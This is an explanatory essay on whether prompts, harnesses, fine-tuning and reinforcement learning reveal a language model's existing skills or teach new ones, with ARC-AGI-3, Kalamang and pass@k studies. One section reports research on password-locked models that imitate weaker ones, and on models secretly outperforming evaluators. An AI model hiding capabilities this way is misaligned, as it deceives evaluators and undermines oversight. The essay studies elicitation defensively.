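Examples differ in how many bits of information they supply. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single label can settle which of many rules is correct. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 1,000 rules, and only one of them labels a certain item "yes". If the label is "yes", it supplies about 10 bits, because the model gave it a probability of one in 1,000. Such surprises are rare, and a yes/no label supplies at most one bit on average. So a large improvement after one example may mean that the model chose among rules it already held, but we need to know roughly how many rules it was choosing from.

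### How much is in the weights of a real model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned the superficial alignment hypothesis into a claim about program length. They measure the complexity of a task, $C(T_\delta)$, by how short a program can be and still reach a chosen score $\delta$ on task $T$. A second measure, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, lets the program use a model's weights, $\theta$. The difference is the information the model contains about the task:

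$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Chollet's measure of priors compares almost the same two lengths, but expresses the result as a share of the solution's length. By this measure, the universal transformer contains almost no information about any particular task. Access to it barely shortens the program you have to write, because the prompt still has to spell that program out. We would not say it already knew Basque, even though it could do any task with the right prompt.

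Pretrained language models, by contrast, can need very little added information to become much better at a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that adapt a model to a task by adding a compressed prompt, training it on compressed examples or changing some of its weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of OLMo3-32B from below 30% to 72.2%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best accuracy they could reach with any program was 67.6% after pretraining but only 1.1% when the weights were random. Pretraining had therefore probably given these models most of what they needed for school arithmetic.

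The answer can change with the level of performance. After pretraining, a third model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. It would be odd to describe using a program that long as bringing out an existing skill. But every such length is an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist. Nobody can calculate $I$ either, because that would require knowing the shortest program that solves maths problems without a language model.

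The size of a change to the weights is also a poor measure of how much information was taught. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used label assignments known to contain 4 to 512 bits of information. An estimate based on predicting the labels ranked the assignments correctly and was 1.1 to 3.5 times the true amount. A measure based on compressing the result of fine-tuning did not consistently rise with the number of bits taught.

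### Four ways a prompt can lead to a skill

With the count of bits and the amount of computing, we can separate four cases that the argument from fixed weights runs together.

| Case | What the prompt supplies | What else the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored skill | Enough to identify the task | Little computing | Sorting film reviews |
| Skill derivable by reasoning | A statement of the problem | Sometimes a great deal of computing | Working out how to win a small board game from its rules |
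| Skill learned from the context | Information about the task that the weights lack | A procedure that can use it | Applying a labelling invented after training |
| Skill that needs new training | Nothing that is enough within the limits | Different weights | Learning a coefficient of 2 with a network that only chooses between 1 and −1 |

Most real tasks are mixtures. A model playing an unexplained ARC-AGI-3 game gets information from its actions, reasons about what it has seen, and uses what it already knew about games in general. Still, the count shows how much each part contributes. If the weights don't contain enough information to determine what a button does, the model can't work it out by reasoning and has to press the button to find out.

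The last two cases depend on how long a prompt the model can take. If a model needs 10 million tokens of examples to learn a skill but its context window holds only 1 million, it needs new training, though a model with the same learning procedure and a large enough context window would not.

### Few bits in, much computing

Skills that a model can derive by reasoning are the hardest to classify. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and together with the aim of winning they determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by checking every possible continuation, though no real computer could finish the search. If we ignore running time, anyone who knows the rules and how to search already has nearly everything needed to play perfectly. On that view, AlphaZero's training added almost nothing to the rules, although it turned a player that moved at random into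 one that beat Stockfish.

The same problem arises when a language model reasons at length. Suppose a model is given only the rules of a new board game and writes 200,000 tokens of analysis, ending in a one-page strategy. Before the analysis, it won 10% of its games when allowed 1,000 tokens per move. With the page in its prompt, it wins 90% under the same limit. A second copy of the model could also win 90% by reading the page, without repeating the analysis.

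It would be misleading to say that the model could already play well, because at 1,000 tokens per move it could not. But it would be equally misleading to treat the strategy as outside information, since the model worked it out from the rules. The model had the skill at a high cost and acquired it at a low one. A definition of capability can express this only if it includes a limit on cost. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on running time in their definition, but it is easy to add one:

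$$C_B(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{ \operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \text{ and } \operatorname{time}(P_\theta) \le B \right\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the weights, and $B$ is the most computation it may use on each question. If $B$ is enormous, exhaustive search is allowed, so a short program can play perfect chess. With a realistic $B$, the program needs a good deal of chess knowledge, so it is longer.

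The number of attempts also needs a limit. Most language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts they would eventually produce a correct proof of any theorem, as would a program that typed at random. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a computing budget. It treats a task as beyond the model if this probability is close to zero, and as a capability only if it is above a chosen threshold. Tasks in between are ones the model solves occasionally.

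Someone who generates a million answers and picks out the right one also contributes up to about 20 bits of information, as does someone who tries a million prompts and reports the one that worked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the search that found it, so even a short program may have required a long search. A claim about a latent capability is therefore incomplete without limits on the length of the prompt, the computing and number of attempts the model gets, and the effort spent searching for the prompt.

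These limits matter to people who assess dangerous capabilities. Donoway and colleagues note that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. If "latent" covers everything the weights could do with unlimited resources, the term is useless for these assessments.

### What philosophers mean by an ability

Aristotle distinguishes between having a skill and being able to learn it in *On the Soul*, where he describes two kinds of potential knower. One person is a potential knower because of the kind of being they are, and needs instruction to become a knower. Another has already learned grammar and can use it at will, for instance to recognise a particular letter A. In the translation on the website Elpenor, Aristotle says that going from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else".

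A prompt that names a stored task leads to Aristotle's second step, using knowledge already acquired, while a prompt that supplies an unfamiliar labelling leads to the first, acquiring it. Under the argument from fixed weights, both prompts lead to the second step. Aristotle's division does not settle the board game case, though, because a person who knows the rules but has not yet worked out a strategy has only some of the relevant knowledge.

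Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A pianist on a ship with no piano has the general ability to play the piano, but not the specific ability to play it there and then. A frozen model has the general ability to learn labellings, but not the general ability to apply every labelling it could learn. The pianist already knows how to play and lacks only the instrument, whereas the missing labels contain the information the model needs to apply the labelling.

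Harding and Sharadin drew on such accounts of human ability when they defined a model's capabilities by what it reliably does when it "tries" under appropriate conditions. Those conditions include the choice of prompt, and "trying" means only that the task best explains the output. One test is whether the output changes when a relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when an irrelevant part does. Suppose someone prompts a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also say 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't "trying" to add.

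The definition handles refusals well. A model post-trained not to write insults may still be able to write them, since it would succeed if it tried. The definition also explains how a perfect output filter can stop a model from doing something in one product without removing its general ability to do it.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that some suitable prompt exists. A full manual for a newly invented card game is a possible prompt, and a model that read it might play well and respond properly to every change in the cards. If so, the definition implies that the model could play the game before anyone invented it. The test for "trying" excludes prompts that give away the answer, but not prompts that teach the task. A universal transformer, which Harding and Sharadin do not consider, would therefore have every computable ability. To avoid this, the definition would need to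 limit how much information about the task the prompt may contain.

Two of their other suggestions point towards such a limit. They propose that the amount of computing needed to fine-tune a model for a task might indicate how hard the capability is to elicit. They also suggest that whatever stays fixed across all tests of a model should count as part of it. If every test includes the card-game manual, the tests are of the model and manual together, which can play the game.

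### The power to learn and the list of skills

If some skills come from the context, a list of skills is the wrong way to describe what the weights can do. For the network that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions, the list would be endless, with an entry for every set of coefficients. The same learning procedure, applied to different prompts, produces all of these skills, so a short description of that procedure covers them all.

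An evaluator who takes this view would ask which kinds of rule a model can learn, how many examples it needs and how much computing it uses. A list of tasks that the model performs well today would still help someone who wanted one of those tasks done, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model could do next month with a document that nobody has written yet.

There is a good case that every skill the procedure can learn is already in the weights. Every learning procedure has a limited range, and the weights fix that range. Recognising a stored task means choosing one of 1,000 possibilities, which takes about 10 bits. Learning an arbitrary labelling can be described in the same way, as choosing one of $2^{500}$ possibilities, which takes 500 bits. The weights determine both sets of possibilities, so on this account learning is selection from a very large set.

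Much of this is true, and of people as well, since nobody can learn what the human brain cannot represent. But being able to represent something is different from having stored it. A network can store 1,000 tasks separately, but it could never do the same for $2^{500}$ labellings, which far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The weights make each labelling possible, but the model also needed information about which one is correct, and the weights don't record that.

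The objection has more force between these extremes. Wind's 2020 program for ARC had 142 operations on grids, which make about 2.9 million different sequences of three, so choosing one takes 21 bits. One could argue either way about whether the program already had the rule for a puzzle that needed three operations. It had all the parts and a method of combining them, but it had never put those three together. The number of bits measures how much information the demonstrations had to supply, but any threshold for saying "learned" instead of "selected" would be a convention.

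A defender of the original argument can also point out that the prompt does not change the weights and that the skill is gone when the context ends, so the model itself seems to have acquired nothing. This is fair if "the model" means the weights alone. But the running system, made up of the weights and the numbers it has calculated from its context, does gain the skill, and keeps it only as long as it keeps those numbers. A person who learned a card game in the evening and forgot it overnight would still have learned it, but we would not call them a card player the next morning. For the same reason, it is misleading to credit a set of weights with every skill it has briefly supported.

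The hardest problem for the acquisition view is the practical one of finding out what the weights already hold. The count of newly learned bits depends on this, and nobody knows it in detail for a language model. We can be sure that a model did not know the results of coin tosses made after its training ended. It is harder to be sure about the rules of a new card game, because they may resemble those of a hundred games in the pretraining text. A prompt that seems to supply 500 new bits may then supply only 30.

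## How can an experiment tell a revealed skill from a newly learned one?

Researchers have to test indirectly whether a prompt revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. They can test the model on material it has never seen, ask it to use the same rule in several ways, change only the software around it, or train it further and measure how fast it improves.

### Translating a language from one grammar book

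Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, so a model can learn very little of it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored the models' translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation.

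The best model scores were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The gap was larger for translation into Kalamang (11.2 points) than into English (6.9), perhaps because fluency in English makes it easier to build a plausible English sentence from a few recognised words. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

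*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) investigated which part of a grammar book had helped a model translate the language it described. A grammar book contains explanations and many example sentences with translations. Separating the two showed that almost all the improvement came from the examples, although the model had seemed to acquire the skill from the explanations. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model gave comparable results. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

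The models still learned something from the prompt, because they needed Kalamang words that their weights did not supply. But they seem to have learned mainly how words and phrases translate, and very little from the descriptions of grammar.

*Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines why explanations help models so little. It pairs individual grammar rules of Zhuang, a language of southern China, with sentences that test them. Models often failed to find the relevant rule. When given the rule, they could apply it if it was simple but had trouble if it was complicated. Writing the rules as short computer programs helped models both find and apply them, so part of the problem was the form of the explanation.

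Unseen material is rarely entirely unfamiliar. Kalamang has borrowed words from Malay, which language models know, and the test materials have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them. Researchers could avoid both problems by having a program invent a vocabulary after a model's training ends, but the invented language's grammar would probably still resemble grammars in the model's training data.

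### Using one inferred rule in five ways

A standard ARC puzzle asks for one output grid, so a model can pass without a rule that it could use for anything else. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test whether a model can use the rule from each puzzle in five other ways. In one puzzle, each row of a 3-by-3 grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The model has to:

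- write a program that carries out the rule (Definition);
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it (Classification);
- make up a new pair that follows it (Constrained Generation);
- repair a pair that breaks it (Editing);
- work out an input that would produce a given output (Inversion).

Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five other tests on 21% to 58%. Each model's second score was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its first.

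Some of this fall is expected because a model has to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The models did 7 to 19 points better than their own pass rates would predict under independence, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others. But requiring all five passes also changed how some models ranked. Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4% of the standard puzzles and MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9%, yet Kimi passed all five tests on 38.6% of them, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax.

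Much of the failure also seems to come from ordinary unreliability. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given a single kind of test five times. Testing several uses of the rule therefore exposed more failures, but repetition alone would probably have exposed most of them.

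The models also sometimes wrote a correct program for the rule but gave a wrong answer on another test. The program's output matched the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time, so the model was usually not following the rule it had written. But Beger and colleagues ran every test in a new context, so the model had to infer the rule again each time and may have inferred a different one. Putting all five tests in one conversation would show whether a model can keep using a rule it has found.

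Beger and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on the public puzzles, so they made 50 new ones. On these, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers estimate that the new puzzles are also harder, and we don't know how well ordinary people would do on the five tests. So the lower scores could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

Transfer shows whether the model has a usable rule or only an answer. Transfer alone cannot show whether the model just learned that rule, since a model that already knew how to rotate a grid could also use the rule in all five ways. To show that the model learned the rule, the researcher also needs evidence that it was not already in the weights.

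### Changing only the harness

If a model's score rises when its harness changes but its weights stay the same, the new harness may have removed an obstacle or supplied part of the skill. Changing only the harness has sometimes raised a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by a very large amount.

| Model and games | Without the added support | With it | What changed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Model keeps its reasoning; software summarises old context |
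| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, hidden games | 62.7% | 98.6% | Same kind of change |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Model carries its reasoning between moves |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reported December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Same kind of change |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, public games | 24.0% | 41.2% | Complete log of the game |
| Opus 4.6, a variant of the game TR87 | 0% | 97.1% | Hand-built harness |
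| Opus 4.6, the game BP35 | 0% | 0% | Same hand-built harness |

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's changes. Its official score of 7.8% isn't comparable because it came from the hidden games, which are harder. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced the difference on the public games to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model then used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

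OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. On the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's notes, Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort. On the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its reasoning, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium upwards. The best run, at high effort, cost $18,817, compared with $40,705 at the same effort on the Standard harness. One explanation is that, on the Standard harness, the model spent part of the extra effort recovering what it had already worked out.

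Neither of these changes gives the model any information about a particular game, so they removed an obstacle. Its skill at each game was still new, because it had to discover the controls and the goal from its own actions. The better harness revealed an ability to learn over a long series of moves. One experiment can therefore reveal a general ability to learn and also record the learning of a new skill.

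Faisal's gaps, reported in December, are 29.7 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 47.7 for Gemini 4 Argon. They also affect comparisons between models. Gemini scores about 20 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness, but only 2.5 points below it when both can keep their reasoning. The Standard scores partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself.

### Giving the model a complete record

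Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, ran a more controlled comparison with two coding agents, which are language models that can read and write files and run programs. Both agents used the same model and tools, but only one had a log of every board, action and result. With GPT-5.5, the average score on the 25 public games was 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it.

The results across games fit the idea that the log removed an obstacle to memory. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows most of what a player needs to know. In a maze game where the player controls two blocks at once, it raised the score from 34.2% to 100%. Fox and colleagues also deleted the agents' own files after every call to the model. The agent with the log lost only half a point, while the agent without the log lost about four points because it had depended on its own notes.

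GPT-5.5 also scored higher with more tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search the log for text, and 38.3% when it could also write Python programs. Python contains no information about the games, but it carries out long calculations reliably. In the maze game, the agent wrote a small simulation and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. That skill belongs to the model and the Python interpreter together, and the experiment does not show what the model could do without the interpreter.

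Fox and colleagues also tested memory across repeated attempts at NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. The agent with the log kept it between attempts. On the first attempt, it did only slightly better than the agent without a log. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. A best score tends to rise over repeated attempts through luck alone, so the difference between the two agents is better evidence of learning than the rise. But all five attempts took place in the same dungeon because they used the same random seed, so the agent may have learned its way around that dungeon without getting better at NetHack in general.

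### Harnesses that supply part of the skill

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, describes an extreme case in which ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The harness supplies the entire skill, so a model using it would learn nothing. This is one reason ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores for ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, but these come from public games, and the harnesses' developers report them without independent checks.

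A model can also get the skill from another model. Bedi (2026), who released software for such experiments, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini still had to interpret and apply the manuals, but GPT-5.6 had done much of the exploring. We would need Gemini's score without the manuals to find out how much they contributed.

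The Schema harness is harder to classify. It has the model write a function that predicts the next board, check the function against recorded moves, and then search for a winning plan. In an announcement quoted by the forum user westurner, the developers claim 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Schema supplies a strategy for discovering and using a game's rules, but not the rules themselves. On Chollet's measure, that strategy is part of the combined system's priors.

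Models may need less of this help than the 99% suggests. That score is the better of up to two attempts at each game, with as many as 3,000 actions allowed. When Fox and colleagues limited both harnesses to 500 actions and took the better of two attempts, Schema scored 84.4% and their own agent 82.1%. Their agent's prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to build a simulation, but the agent built one in the maze game. So at least some of Schema's instructions describe what a capable model would do without them. Rodionov's earlier harness had combined several ideas, and nobody could tell which one mattered, so for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) he designed four agents, each adding or changing a component.

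A result for Opus 4.6 is widely cited as proof that hand-built harnesses work only on games their developers know. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. The Decoder described the TR87 variant as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI-3* likewise concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

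However, TR87 is not one of the three games, and the researchers report that they did not have access to the full public set when they built the harnesses. Unless they had seen some version of TR87, both games were new to them, and the harness worked on TR87 but failed on BP35. In that case, the harness could not have contained TR87's rules, but it may have supplied a strategy that suits TR87 and not BP35. Two games are too few to show how often that happens.

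According to The Decoder, Chollet has proposed excluding harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, and accepting general settings that are available to every customer. This rule works well for a public leaderboard, but it is less exact about learning, because a general tool can still perform much of the task, as Python did for GPT-5.5. A harness made specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can also help with games its developers have never seen. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, which uses fully private games, with a score of 72.56%, as Faisal reports.

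### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that succeeded. The model then gets more problems right, but it may only be producing more often the correct solutions it could already produce occasionally.

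Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, they generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of $k$ is to include at least one of those:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

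With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The final score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems before training, and a 50% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two after training. These numbers give the following scores.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---:|---:|---:|
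| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original solves more of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but with many attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The original models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that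 current methods mostly make existing solutions more likely and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did widen that range.

A high score after hundreds of attempts can include lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues addressed this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They also tested programming, where a guess almost never works.

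Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. This weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion for mathematics, although another language model checked the reasoning and may have made mistakes.

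Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tasks, where the original was already strong, pass@k with many attempts stayed level or fell. The earlier findings and those in *ProRL* can both be right, for different tasks and lengths of training.

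No finite number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. A better test starts with a skill the model is known to lack, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two functions. The model learned to apply combinations it had not trained on, including longer ones, while ordinary training on the same kind of data did not achieve this. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model a reliable way to combine functions it already knew.

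Part of the disagreement is about what to call the improvement. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time without learning any new kind of step. Someone who can check thousands of attempts could already have got the solution from the original model, but for someone who needs a right answer on the first attempt, the trained model can do something the original could not.

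### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden skill

If fine-tuning on a few examples produces a large improvement in a complicated skill, most of that skill was probably in the weights already. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore use fine-tuning to check whether a model that fails a test still has the skill. To find out how well this method works, they need a model they know has a hidden skill.

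In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance without the password. Training a model to use one locked skill could also unlock others, even some locked with a different password.

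If training on examples of one skill also improves a second, unrelated skill, that is especially good evidence that the second skill was revealed rather than newly learned. Examples that contain no information about the second skill cannot have taught it, so the improvement must come from what the weights already held.

Reinforcement learning also recovered many of the locked skills when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Evaluators may not have good demonstrations if the model is secretly better at the task than the people who would write them.

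Fast improvement is weaker evidence of an existing skill when the task is simple, because a model can learn a simple rule from a few examples. One check is to fine-tune a second model, known to lack the skill, on the same examples. If it improves just as quickly, the examples were enough to teach the skill. Slow improvement does not prove that the skill was absent, because some hidden skills may be hard to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to hide the skills they tested, and skills hidden in another way may be harder to recover.

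### Controls for a sound experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can learn a new card game from a manual. Hand-written rules may resemble those of familiar games, so it would be safer to freeze the model first and then have a program choose at random which cards beat which. The researchers should also keep the test hands private. ARC Prize reports its top scores only on hidden puzzles for the same reason.

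The researchers then need the model's score without the manual as a baseline. They would also test the model with a manual of the same length in which the card rankings are shuffled. If it plays as well with the shuffled manual as with the real one, it is not using the rankings. Comparing this score with the baseline would also show whether the manual helps only by reminding the model that it is playing a card game.

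Experimenters can next measure how the score changes as the model reads more of the manual or sees more example games. If the score rises only when the model receives a rule it needs, the model is probably using that rule. They should repeat the test many times, because one lucky run can look like learning.

To test transfer, researchers could ask the model to spot illegal moves, explain why a hand lost, or play with a larger deck under the same rules. They should do this in the conversation where the model read the manual. Separately, they could supply the manual again in a new conversation to test how reliably the model can learn the game from the start.

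Finally, the researchers should report the number of attempts, the tokens used, the money spent, the tools in the harness, and any help people gave after watching the model fail. The choice of attempts and budget can change a result considerably. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when Fox and colleagues averaged its runs, but 60.1% when they took each game's best of five. Claude Fable 5 scored 94.6% with one attempt at each of the 25 games and up to 2,000 actions allowed, at a cost of $1,500. One game accounted for $298 of their spending on that model.

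## What does it mean to say that language models cannot produce anything new?

A model that reads the manual of a newly invented card game and then plays well is doing something its training text could not have described. Many people would still say that language models cannot produce anything new. They may mean that machines only follow orders, that models combine pieces of text they have seen, that they retrieve answers instead of reasoning, or that they only blend patterns stored in their weights. These are different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

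### Following orders

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines she knew but did not rule out a machine that learns. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated a learning machine, if such a machine is possible.

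AlphaZero shows how learning weakens Lovelace's objection, because nobody told it which openings to play or how much a bishop is worth.

Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught, or come from applying well-known principles. This reply shows that a standard strict enough to exclude every machine might exclude people too, but it doesn't show that machines can be original.

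He preferred to discuss whether machines can surprise us, and said they often surprised him. He thought people doubt this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Surprise is a weak test of novelty, since a table of random digits is also unpredictable. His point about consequences is better, since centuries of chess had not uncovered all the good strategies that follow from its rules.

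Turing ended by comparing minds to atomic piles (nuclear reactors). In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He suggested that most minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

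### Stitching and retrieving

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the second claim its popular name. The linguist Emily Bender explained the metaphor to Tech Brew (2021), saying that a language model is "haphazardly fitting together what it's seen in training data". She mainly disputes the belief that models understand language. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language, and argues that a language model captures only how word forms are distributed in text. If she is right, a model's poem has meaning only because readers supply it, though the poem could still be one that nobody had written before.

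Whether "stitching together" text rules out novelty depends on the size of the pieces. If the pieces are single words, every book is stitched together from earlier text. If they are whole paragraphs, researchers can search the training text for them. Such searches do find long repeated passages, but these cannot account for everything a model writes. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence could be any of 10 plausible words. That allows $10^{20}$ sentences, and a training text of ten trillion words could contain at most one in ten million of them. New strings of words are therefore easy to produce, and people who call models parrots usually mean that models cannot produce new ideas.

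In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored, a language model reconstructs something likely from many texts at once. Its answer can therefore be new without any reasoning behind it.

Kambhampati's group tested models on planning problems in which a robot hand has to stack blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the group replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none. Changing the names would not affect a planner that worked from the rules, so the result supports Kambhampati's account of GPT-4. The account fits later models less well. In 2024 the group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length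 before answering, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the renamed ones.

Kambhampati also recommends pairing a language model with a program that checks its proposals. Such a pair could find a correct plan that nobody had written down, even if the model were only retrieving.

### Blending stored programs

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) compares a language model to a database of programs. He starts with word2vec, a 2013 system that turned each word into a list of numbers. Researchers found that they could subtract the numbers for "man" from those for "king", add those for "woman", and get numbers close to those for "queen". Chollet thinks language models store millions of far more complicated operations of this kind. If someone asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select an operation,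 and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

Chollet describes a language model as a continuous database of programs, so a point between two stored programs is also a program. He concluded that people can get much more out of a model than its training put in, although some of it will be wrong or meaningless. He therefore accepted that a model can produce more than copies, but denied that it could adapt to an unfamiliar task. In February 2024 he wrote that memorization works as long as there is no need to adapt to novelty (quoted on Willison's blog). A few months later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year.

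OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in December, and Chollet revised his view. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that earlier models could only "memorize, fetch, apply", whereas adapting to novelty also requires recombining what one knows into a new program for the task. He thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He had two reservations. The chains are written in ordinary language, so another model has to evaluate them, and its evaluations may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. o3 also relied on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

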